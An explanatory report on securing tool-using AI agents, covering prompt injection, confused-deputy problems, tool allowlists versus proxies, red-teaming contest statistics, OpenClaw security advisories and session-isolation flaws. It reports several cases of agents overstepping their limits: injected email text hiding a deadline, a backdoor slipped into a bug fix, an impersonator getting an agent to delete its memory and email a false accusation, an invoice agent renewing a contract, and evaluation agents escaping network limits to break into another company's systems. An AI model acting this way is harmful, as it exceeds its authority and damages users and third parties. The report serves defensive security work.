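# Security boundaries for tool-using AI agents: sessions, queued actions, sub-agents and credentials

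## How a tool-using agent works and where its authority comes from

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools in a loop. People use agents to repair code, answer mail and process invoices, and most of this work requires access to private files and accounts. It also involves reading web pages, documents and messages that strangers may have written. A security boundary is a check outside the model that blocks an action unless someone entitled to authorize it has done so. The way the loop works determines where these boundaries can be placed and why a well-behaved model can't replace them.

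The harness is the software around the model. It runs the model, supplies its context (the text the model works from) and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for a named operation with given arguments, such as "read file" with a file name.

### One pass through the loop

According to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer supplies a list of tools and describes the inputs each one accepts. The model outputs a request that names a tool, the harness runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model receives the tool's description and results, but never its code.

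Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building kit includes an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first pass, the model requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and returns three failures. On the second, the model requests two files and receives their contents. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, which succeeds. The model then replies in text without a tool call, and the loop ends. Anthropic calls each pass a "turn", but OpenAI uses that word for everything between a user's message and the final reply, so "pass" is less ambiguous.

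The harness assembles the model's full input each time it calls the model. According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the input for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contains general instructions, tool descriptions, a message about file and network permissions, the user's standing instructions, the current folder and finally the request. Every message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. After a tool call, the harness appends the call and its output to the input and sends all of it again.

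So a sentence that the agent read on a web page on the third pass is normally still in its input on the thirtieth. The exception is compaction, in which the harness replaces older messages with a summary to save space. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction, so a limit stated only in the prompt can be lost halfway through a long job.

### Who can write to the context

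Prompt injection means redirecting an agent by planting instructions in content it will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the system, because the system itself feeds the CV to the model.

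Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a web form's input ran as a database command. Engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which mark the input as data so that the database engine can't interpret it as an instruction. David C argues that language models offer no place to apply an equivalent fix, because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one. Developers can label the data and train the model to give priority to some parts of the sequence, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate data from instructions. He thinks there may never be a complete remedy.

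It is therefore worth asking who can influence each part of the loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates a trusted core, whose compromise would undermine the whole system, from everything else. The table uses that division and adds tool descriptions.

| Part of the loop | Who can influence it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, sandbox, store of secrets | The operator | Trusted |
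| System prompt | The operator | Trusted |
| User's request | The user, who may paste in text from elsewhere | Untrusted |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, and whoever runs a connected tool server | As trustworthy as that server |
| Tool results: pages, files, mail | Anyone who can write to the source | Untrusted |
| Model's output | Everyone above | Untrusted |

Tool descriptions need their own row because many tools come from third parties. Developers often connect these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to link AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation, Bolin notes, so a review at installation covers only what the server offered then.

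Dehghantanha counts the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, as part of the trusted core, yet calls the model an "untrusted code generator." Both descriptions are right. The operator has to guard the weights because someone who tampered with them could subvert everything, but a model with intact weights can still turn hostile text into a hostile request. Dehghantanha therefore advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is a worst-case design assumption, not an estimate of how often injection succeeds. Training and labelling lower the odds, and output filters may catch some of the rest, but a boundary has to hold when all of these fail.

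### What turns text into action

A model can't delete a customer table just by writing "delete the customer table". The same request empties the table if the operator has given the harness a database tool, an administrator's password and a network path to the database. All of the agent's power over the table comes from these three things.

Many of these credentials are bearer credentials, which are keys or tokens that work for whoever holds them. The service receiving a token checks it but cannot tell whether the request came from the user's wishes or from text in a stranger's email. David C therefore describes the worst case of an injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Keeping the secret in a separate service, called a credential broker, stops the agent from leaking it, but the agent can still send the broker the wrong request.

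OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, distinguishes what an agent can reach from its blast radius, the harm still possible with the controls in force. For example, if an agent summarizes customer cases and drafts replies, requiring a person to approve each reply limits which replies are sent, but the sensitive records the agent has already read may still get out through another permitted path.

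A harness doesn't automatically limit the damage an agent can do. Codex runs its own shell tool, which executes commands on the user's machine, in a sandbox that restricts file and network access. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only that tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to provide their own guardrails. Tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, have usually finished executing by the time the developer's application receives the response, so the developer's main chance to refuse comes earlier, when choosing whether to enable the tool.

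When the harness denies a call, the model receives the rejection as a tool result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Users often want this behavior, but it means that blocking one tool achieves little if another can produce the same effect.

An agent's authority can outlast a single pass and spread to other agents. A session is a bounded run of an agent for a given user or task, with its own context, permissions and state. Resuming a session in Anthropic's kit restores its full context, including any hostile text in it. A queued action is one that a person or agent decides on or approves now and the harness carries out later, when the facts or the permission behind it may have changed. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. In Anthropic's kit, a sub-agent returns only its final response, so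 the parent agent works from a summary of sources it hasn't read.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on behalf of others long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It stored them in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there.

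The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler held a licence for that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No part of the system had malfunctioned. The compiler was a deputy, a program that acts for others with authority of its own. It had authority from both the customer who had started it and the licence from Tymshare. It needed the licence to write the statistics and only the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. The operating system never checked whether the customer was allowed to write to the billing file.

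The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some people had good reasons to send output to that directory. Tymshare added a way for programs to select one of two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority didn't involve files. For agents, Hardy's most important observation is that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody else granted the licence. An operator can make a working agent's code wrong in the same way, without changing it, by connecting the agent to one more account.

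Miller, Yee and Shapiro use the term ambient authority in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. With ordinary file permissions, for example, a program names a file and the system checks whether that program may have it. An email tool that accepts any recipient and sends from the user's account works similarly. The agent names a recipient, possibly one from a page it has just read, and the tool automatically applies the user's full authority.

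The alternative is a capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file only, and the customer would have supplied one for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to supply. Because a capability combines the name and the permission, nobody can use one party's name for a file with another party's permission to access it.

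This carries over to agents only in part. A compiler with two capabilities uses each one where its code directs, but an agent chooses between them based on its context, some of which an outsider may have written. Miller and colleagues describe a related failure in ordinary software, in which a program holds separate keys but tries all of them on every door. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable," in contrast to classical deputies, which programmers can repair. Capabilities still help, because an agent can't misuse one it doesn't hold. Under the principle of least privilege, in Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." They offered the principle mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors, and it doesn't assume that the program behaves well.

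### Deciding and enforcing

Someone still has to decide which privileges a job needs, and something has to hold the agent to them. In the terminology of NIST, the US standards institute, a policy decision point evaluates a request against the applicable policies and computes an answer, and a policy enforcement point carries out that answer when a request for a protected resource arrives. One program may do both, but it's easy to build the first and forget the second. In Codex, the sandbox enforces the decision that the permissions message in the prompt describes to the model.

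In Anthropic's kit, a developer can enforce a decision with a hook, a piece of the developer's own code that runs before a tool call and can reject it. The hook runs outside the model's context, so hostile text in that context can't rewrite it unless the agent has a tool that can edit the hook's files. OpenAI recommends putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, for example by enforcing payment thresholds at the payment step. It allows a second model to review actions and recommend escalation, but only as advice and never as the sole protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

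Enforcement works only if it checks the right conditions. OpenAI's guide illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be on the permitted list and the amount within the limit. An employee would recognize the renewal as a new commitment and escalate it, and conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent, however, may infer that the renewal serves its task and attempt the payment.

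In this example, each component permits the payment, but the organization never authorized the agent to sign a contract, which has legal consequences that paying a bill does not. This happens without an attacker or a stolen or forged credential. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval for new commitments, while letting routine invoices through.

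It is hard to make software recognize the difference. If a payment request contains a valid credential, a familiar vendor and an acceptable sum, the payment service cannot distinguish it from the last fifty. It could if every request had to refer to an invoice that a person or a fixed rule had already approved. The renewal has no such invoice, so the service could refuse it without judging what the agent was trying to do.

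## Why filtering the model's output does not bound what an agent can do

Telling the model what it may not do, or filtering the text it reads and writes, is easier than enforcing limits in the services it calls. These measures make a harmful action less likely, but they don't limit how harmful it can be, because any call that gets past them runs with the agent's full authority. By contrast, a payment service that requires a matching invoice can refuse a renewal payment no matter what the agent wrote.

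### Four places to put a control

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its mail and wants to stop it from sending customer records to outsiders. The company could write that rule into the prompt, or run a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories such as "safe" and "suspicious") on whatever the agent reads or writes. It could also make the mail tool reject recipients outside the company, or let the agent connect only to a short list of network addresses.

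| Control | Information it works from | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The whole context, as the model interprets it | The task or hostile text outweighs the instruction |
| Classifier on text | The words entering or leaving the model | Unfamiliar wording gets through, and so do harmful requests that look routine |
| Check where the tool call runs | The caller, the operation and its arguments | The rule is too broad, misreads the call, or permits a call made for a bad reason |
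| Network limit | The destination, and sometimes the content | Data leaves through a permitted destination, or the harm happens inside the network |

An output filter is weakest when it checks only the agent's final reply, because the tool calls have already run by then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email redirects the agent, which marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so a filter has nothing to catch and the user misses the deadline.

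The operator could instead have the classifier inspect each tool call before the harness runs it. That could prevent an effect, but the classifier's output would still be a prediction from text, and the call here is "mark as read", which a mail assistant makes routinely. A fixed rule there does better only if someone can state it in advance. A rule can identify outside recipients by address, but it's much harder to write one that identifies emails the user would have wanted to see.

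Network limits apply whichever tool the agent uses, including programs it writes itself. But they don't stop the agent from deleting a database inside the network, and it may be able to get out through any address they permit. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation that denied them direct internet access used a permitted software-package server to communicate with one another and then broke into another company's systems.

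### Forbidding a tool and removing it

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared a rule in the prompt with a proxy program that sits between the agent and its MCP tools. Uppala assembled 507 tool descriptions based on services such as Stripe and GitHub and tagged each with a domain, such as payments or analytics. Each of the 200 test tasks encouraged an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, and others implied it, led up to it with a harmless first step, or claimed senior authority.

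Each of three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, it received the tools from both domains and no guidance. In the second, the system prompt also listed the authorized tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, the proxy removed the unauthorized tools before the model received the list. These are the shares of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorized tool:

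| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Unauthorized tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

According to the paper's method section, the models in the first column had no instructions about authorization, and they chose forbidden tools in 48 to 68% of cases. The figure for a rule in the prompt is therefore 4 to 37%. However, the paper's abstract says the models chose forbidden tools in 48 to 68% of cases "even when explicitly instructed not to", and Lee and Lee repeat that range as the result of "prompt-only control".

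That rule improved Llama's compliance a lot and Qwen's only a little. Claims of authority were especially effective against Haiku, which chose an unauthorized tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the allowlist. Uppala concludes that an operator can't predict how well a model will comply from its general ability, though three models are weak evidence for that.

The 0% follows from the design rather than the experiment, because a model can't choose a tool from a list that doesn't contain it. The proxy also checks every call when it arrives, in case injected text supplies the name of a hidden tool. In a local test, filtering the list took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. On 140 legitimate requests, replacing the allowlist with the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9 to 82.1%, lowered Qwen's from 60.7 to 48.6% and left Haiku's at about 19%. The proxy refused no authorized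 call, so Uppala attributes the changes to the different selection of tools offered to each model.

The attack test forced the models to pick a tool, so they couldn't decline or ask a question, and none of the three is a leading model today. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would break such a rule. The proxy's guarantee doesn't depend on them, but it holds only if nobody has tampered with the tool registry or the tokens that identify agents.

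The guarantee also covers only the choice of tool, so an agent with access to the payments tools can still refund the wrong customer. Uppala gave the models 100 requests that none of their authorized tools could satisfy and left them free to call nothing. With the proxy in place, Llama still called a tool in 71% of cases.

Lee and Lee found a similar limit when they tried to protect data. Their rule required removing certain fields from a record before an agent received it. When the rule was only in the prompt, the protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases, because an instruction to the model doesn't change what a tool returns. When a gateway stripped those fields from the tool's results, they reached the model in none of 105 cases. But protected values outside the named fields still got through in all 7 cases that tested this. Hiding tools did not substitute for the gateway, since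 in a separate set of adversarial trials, protected data leaked in 54 of 219 with tools hidden and in 56 of 219 with a rule in the prompt.

### What an attacker gains by trying again

Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming contest on prompt injection, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyze the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

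After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, success required the agent both to take the harmful action and to conceal it in its reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The contest favored the attackers, who could read the conversation up to the point of injection, knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause, and could revise an attack after watching it fail. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. They did not test attacks that build up over several turns.

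Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 8 attempts at the 8.5% rate and about 140 at the 0.5% rate. These figures are only rough, because real attempts are not independent: people learn from failure, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. A low success rate makes an attack slower and more work, which will deter some attackers, but someone who can email ten thousand agents can succeed against some of them without retrying.

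Attackers can also develop an attack on one model or scenario and reuse it on another. CAISI reports that, in tests after the contest, attacks that had beaten the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, while the reverse was less common. One group of attack strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios.

This affects how operators should read a vendor's test results. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers adapted their attacks and got past defenses with a reported attack success rate of 0%. For a filter, 0% means only that no attack in a particular test set has succeeded so far. The proxy's rate is 0% because the tool is absent, so rewording an attack can't raise it.

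The models in the contest date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Gray Swan has kept running the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection.

### Flaws in the boundary itself

A control outside the model also has bugs, because it is software. The most field evidence comes from OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories, or notices of reported flaws, by the component at fault. Researchers filed them between January 31 and April 15, 2026.

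The gateway, which authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts, accounts for 121 advisories. The adapters that receive chat messages account for 119, largely because of how they identified senders. Another 77 concern the check on shell commands, 69 the dispatch of tool calls, 39 the container meant to isolate the agent, and 28 plug-ins and skills (installable instructions that extend the agent). Only 11 concern the model's context window, and the remaining 6 fall into three smaller groups.

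Hostile text accounts for about 2% of the advisories, but that share is not a reliable measure of how much of the problem it causes. An advisory normally describes a defect that the maintainers accept as a bug and can patch. When a model obeys a sentence on a web page, there may be no faulty line of code, and maintainers who regard prompt injection as a known weakness of language models have little reason to issue an advisory for each new example. The totals also depend on where researchers looked. In February the command check was the largest group, with 46 of 190 advisories, but by April it had dropped to third. Suwansathit and colleagues consider the context window structurally significant despite its low count, because an attack there operates above all of the runtime's policy checks.

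The advisories show that many of OpenClaw's flaws were in the parts that authenticate, authorize and contain the agent. The command check, for instance, tried to identify a command from its text without checking what the machine would actually execute, and researchers found several unrelated ways to defeat it. In another case, three flaws, none rated critical, combined to give an attacker control of the host computer. Suwansathit and colleagues blame a design in which each component makes its own decisions about trust, so repairing one doesn't stop attacks that pass through several.

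In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied security concerns that users and developers had reported. They used two language models to search more than 25,000 Reddit posts, then checked the candidates by hand and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues tagged as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. They assigned these reports 521 labels, covering 59 types of weakness, from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of software flaws. The labels cluster around access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution.

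One report can carry several labels, so 521 is not a count of separate flaws. A label means that a report contains evidence of a weakness, but the researchers did not confirm that anyone could exploit it. The search may also have missed relevant posts. A manual check of 200 rejected posts found no errors, but the collection is so large that a few hundred could still have been overlooked. The catalog was designed for conventional software and directs attention to conventional flaws, so Akhond and colleagues added a separate analysis of failures specific to agents.

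The two studies miss different things, but both find serious problems with access control. Neither can show how often attackers succeeded or whether the model or the surrounding software causes more harm. Their findings do suggest that moving a check outside the model is not enough to secure an agent.

### What training and filters add

There is good evidence that model-level measures work. Attacks on the most resistant model in the contest succeeded at one-seventeenth the rate of attacks on the least resistant, and capability alone did not explain the difference. Uppala's allowlist reduced Llama's unauthorized choices from 66% to 4%. According to Lee and Lee, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce agents' measured propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That figure combines the effects of the prompt and the software around the model,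 but it is too large to dismiss. If two agents have the same permissions, the one that resists more attacks is safer.

Permissions also can't separate a harmful action from the user's task when both need the same access. In one kind of contest scenario, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and an injection directs it to insert a backdoor. The agent needs permission to edit the code to fix the bug, and that permission also allows the backdoor. Limiting the permission to the relevant files wouldn't help if the backdoor goes into one of them. The contest's designers deliberately chose harmful actions close to the user's task. To catch them, a person or a model has to examine what the change does.

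The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, made this case to the US government in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). The Forum accepts that conventional controls can govern an agent's environment and tools, but argues that the model and its harness pose risks that those controls were not designed for. It calls for combining fixed rules with defenses that can reason about a situation. Its members have a commercial interest in the reputation of their models, but the backdoor example supports their argument.

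*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes a more formal argument for layers. It divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its tools, and offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Much of this follows from defining the layers as separate, and Chu acknowledges that real attacks cross between them. The theorem is also only about detection, and a boundary can stop an effect without detecting the attack behind it. For example, a mail tool that rejects outside recipients will block a leak to an outside address even if nobody notices the injection.

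Whether an operator can rely on a low failure rate depends on how much damage one failure can do. A good model with a good filter may be enough if the agent misfiles a document once in a thousand attempts and someone can move it back. But if the agent can wipe a production database, the operator has to plan for the one attempt that succeeds, because attackers choose when to try and how often.

### Measuring the worst case

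For this kind of planning, OpenAI uses the blast radius together with two other measures. The reachable surface is everything open to the agent, which includes data, systems, permitted operations and places it can connect to. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make a separate decision.

OpenAI's guide describes a coding agent that a developer asks to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting review. If the repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved software package and turn off a security test, package and repository policies should block both changes. The agent also has no authority to merge its own work.

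The reachable surface here includes the private code, the testing system and any network address the agent can contact. The blast radius includes wasted time and a harmful proposal that a tired reviewer might accept. If any outbound path is open, it also includes a leak of the code, which needs nobody's approval and may be impossible to undo. Without such a path, the worst effect the agent can complete is a bad draft.

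A filter that catches 99% of injections does not change any of the three measures, because the agent can still reach the same systems and an injection that gets through can do the same harm. Removing the agent's access to the package installer shrinks the reachable surface, and requiring review before a merge lowers the maximum completed effect. These measures describe only the worst case. Two agents with identical scores may have very different numbers of incidents, so an operator also needs the attack rates from the contest.

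### What governments recommend

Six national cyber agencies are stricter than most vendors about the use of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the cybersecurity centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on May 1. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them "broad or unrestricted access." OpenAI's guide, by contrast, is for companies that want agents to process invoices and propose software changes under controls.

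The agencies call for least privilege and an authorization check on every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at startup. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They also recommend filters for prompt injection and a second agent to validate new tasks, but say only that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. The guidance is based on expert judgment and hypothetical scenarios rather than experiments.

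In one of those scenarios, an organization gives a patching agent broad write access to its computers. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A text filter could easily let the request through, since it sounds like routine maintenance. The system should have checked whether the insider had the right to delete logs, the same kind of check that Tymshare's compiler lacked.

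*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the comments CAISI received after asking the public about agent security in January 2026. It sets no rules. Commenters widely agreed that agents pose new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and standards.

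A newer document, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and CISA, comes closer to being NIST's own position. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and lists technical controls first and monitoring third. It covers incidents in which an agent breaks through its operator's controls without instructions from the operator or an attacker. A filter that searches for injected instructions would find none in such a case, but a check on the tool call would still work.

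## Keeping one session's identity, memory and permissions apart from another's

A check on a tool call has to determine whose authority the call uses. A request to delete a file may be fine if it comes from the agent's owner but an attack if it comes from a stranger in the same group chat. The check normally relies on the session to tell them apart, so if the harness puts a message in the wrong session, or reopens a session for the wrong person, every later check can work as designed and still allow an action that should be blocked.

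### From a message to a session

OpenClaw illustrates the usual route from a chat message to the model. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, an adapter for each chat service checks each message's sender against a list of permitted senders. The adapter then computes a session key, a label that determines which conversation the message joins, and passes the message to the gateway. The gateway queues it behind any other messages for that session, and the model receives it along with the session's history.

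The list of senders determines who may talk to the agent, and the key determines which history the agent works from, but neither limits what a permitted sender can have the agent do. According to the *Security trust model* page in OpenClaw's documentation, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them.

By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into a single session. That suits an assistant with one user, but if a second user sent a message, the model would answer it with the first user's conversation in its context. For shared agents, OpenClaw recommends a separate session for each combination of channel and sender. An operator can also link one person's accounts on several channels so that they share a session, though a mistaken link would merge two people's conversations. A user can move a conversation's replies to another linked channel without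 starting over.

In Agent Mesh, a product from the software company Solace, the session key for WhatsApp combines the sender's ID with the time the session began. A new session starts after 24 hours of silence, or when the sender begins to act as a different Agent Mesh user. Without the second rule, the agent would apply the new user's permissions to context it had gathered under the old user's permissions.

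Separate sessions don't guarantee isolation. By default, any OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read, search and message every session on its gateway, including other users' transcripts. A sandboxed session can reach only itself and the sessions it started, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcript. OpenClaw's maintainers treat each gateway as one trust boundary, which is reasonable for a personal assistant, and tell operators to run separate gateways for people who don't trust each other. Session settings on a shared gateway mostly keep conversations organized, and an operator can't rely on them to protect one user from another.

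### Names that anyone can adopt

The message channels account for 119 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories, the second-largest group. Chat services usually give each account a permanent ID and a name that its user can change. Several adapters accepted either when checking whether a sender was permitted. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, anyone who adopted a permitted person's display name passed the check. On Telegram, a user can also give up a username and someone else can claim it. The new holder would then inherit access to the agent, perhaps unknowingly.

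The developers had done this on purpose. OpenClaw's test suite included a test confirming that Telegram username matching worked. The fix reversed that test, which now passes only if the adapter blocks the message. The repaired adapters compare only permanent IDs. For Telegram, the maintainers also supplied a tool that looks up the numeric ID behind each username in an existing list, because permitted users would otherwise have lost access immediately.

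Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the channel group to this single recurring cause, but changeable names explain only 13 of the 35 channel advisories in their detailed breakdown, which covers only the February count. Another 10 concern adapters that failed to verify that a message had come from the chat service, and 12 concern leaked credentials or injected content. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for the 84 channel advisories that followed.

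Their diagnosis of the 13 is convincing, though. OpenClaw had 15 adapters, each with its own code for recognizing senders, and developers working on different services made the same mistake. One shared function that accepted only permanent IDs would have prevented all 13.

A model can make this mistake too. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of live OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to the chat service Discord, and most had email accounts. The agents could run any shell command and rewrite their own instructions.

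One researcher asked an agent, Ash, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred such requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash didn't have the earlier conversation or any record of its suspicions. Ash accepted the impostor as its owner and, on request, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The impostor also renamed the agent and reassigned administrative access.

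After the two weeks, a researcher used the same impersonation to report a made-up emergency involving a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire contact list.

Discord gives each user the same permanent ID in every channel, so the information needed to expose the impostor was available both times, but Ash had a history to compare it with only in the first channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, which they call a partial remedy because some platforms lack a stable ID. The model would also still be making the comparison, and a persuasive message might convince it to accept the wrong ID. If the harness compared the IDs before accepting an owner's command, the wording of the message wouldn't affect the check.

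These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an early 2026 model that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Why a session ID proves nothing about the sender

The harness needs a session ID to deliver a message to the right conversation, so the ID travels with the messages and often ends up in logs. If a server also accepts the ID as proof of identity, the ID becomes a bearer credential, and anyone who reads those logs can take over the conversation.

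The Python software kit for building MCP servers had a subtler form of this flaw, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry, rates as high severity. Servers built with the kit authenticated each request but then looked up the session by its ID without checking that the caller had created it. A user with a valid login who had learned another user's session ID could therefore send messages in that user's session and, with one of the two connection methods, read the replies. The IDs were random, so an attacker would have had to obtain one, for example from a log.

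The fixed version records who created each session and compares that with the caller on every request. A mismatch produces the same reply as an unknown session, so the caller can't learn that the ID is real. When many people use a server through one hosted application, the access token may still identify only the application, so the check separates applications but not their users. Operators have to make sure the server also receives each user's identity. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) reports a related flaw in the Ruby kit, which didn't link sessions to users, so anyone with a session's ID could intercept its data.

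OpenClaw's hooks, the addresses through which outside services send it messages, had a version of the problem. A service needed a token to use a hook, but it could then choose which session its message joined by supplying that session's key. GitLab's *GHSA-hv93-r4j3-q65f* (2026) attributes the flaw to accepting keys from outside, since predictable keys would have been harmless if callers couldn't choose among them. A message placed in someone else's session could influence later replies for as long as that session stayed in use. According to Miggo's *GHSA-hv93-r4j3-q65f*, the fix rejects a caller's choice of session unless the operator has allowed it, and lets the operator set a fixed default or limit the choice to certain keys.

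Two months later, the same restriction turned out to be missing on a second path. Operators could configure OpenClaw to build the session key from a template, and GitLab's *GHSA-2xcp-x87w-q377* (2026) explains that outside data could influence that key even with the new setting off. The maintainers had added the check only where the first report found the problem, but it should have applied wherever a session key enters the system.

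### When the gateway accepts the wrong caller

OpenClaw's gateway has 121 advisories, the most of any component. Of these, 7 are critical and 47 are high severity. All the other components depend on the gateway, so a mistake there can affect any of them. Suwansathit and colleagues examined the 40 gateway advisories in the February count, some of which involve stolen tokens, ways around authorization and flaws in the handling of web content.

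The main example is a set of three flaws that together gave an attacker control of the host computer. The code that connects to the gateway accepted an address from a tool call without checking that it belonged to a known gateway, and sent its access token there. The gateway then treated anyone with that token as the operator. Finally, the route for ordinary commands also accepted changes to the list of commands that could run without approval. The code now connects only to addresses the operator has configured, and the gateway no longer accepts changes to approval settings through that route.

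Each of these assumptions is sensible if the caller is the operator, but the later components could not verify that because they all relied on the gateway's initial check. Requiring stronger proof of identity before a change to the approval rules would have limited the damage from a stolen token, and Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a separate, more trusted procedure for such changes.

The advisory counts probably understate how often one session can affect another. Under OpenClaw's current policy, maintainers take no action on reports that rely only on prompt injection, require hostile users on a shared gateway, or describe agents reading each other's sessions by default. Someone who shares an agent with strangers might consider all of these security problems.

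### Sessions in the current MCP specification

The current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, has no sessions. In earlier versions, an application and a server agreed on a protocol version and a set of features when they connected, and later requests relied on that agreement. Now every request includes this information, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request also includes the caller's credentials, so a server can check them each time, as the six national cyber agencies advise.

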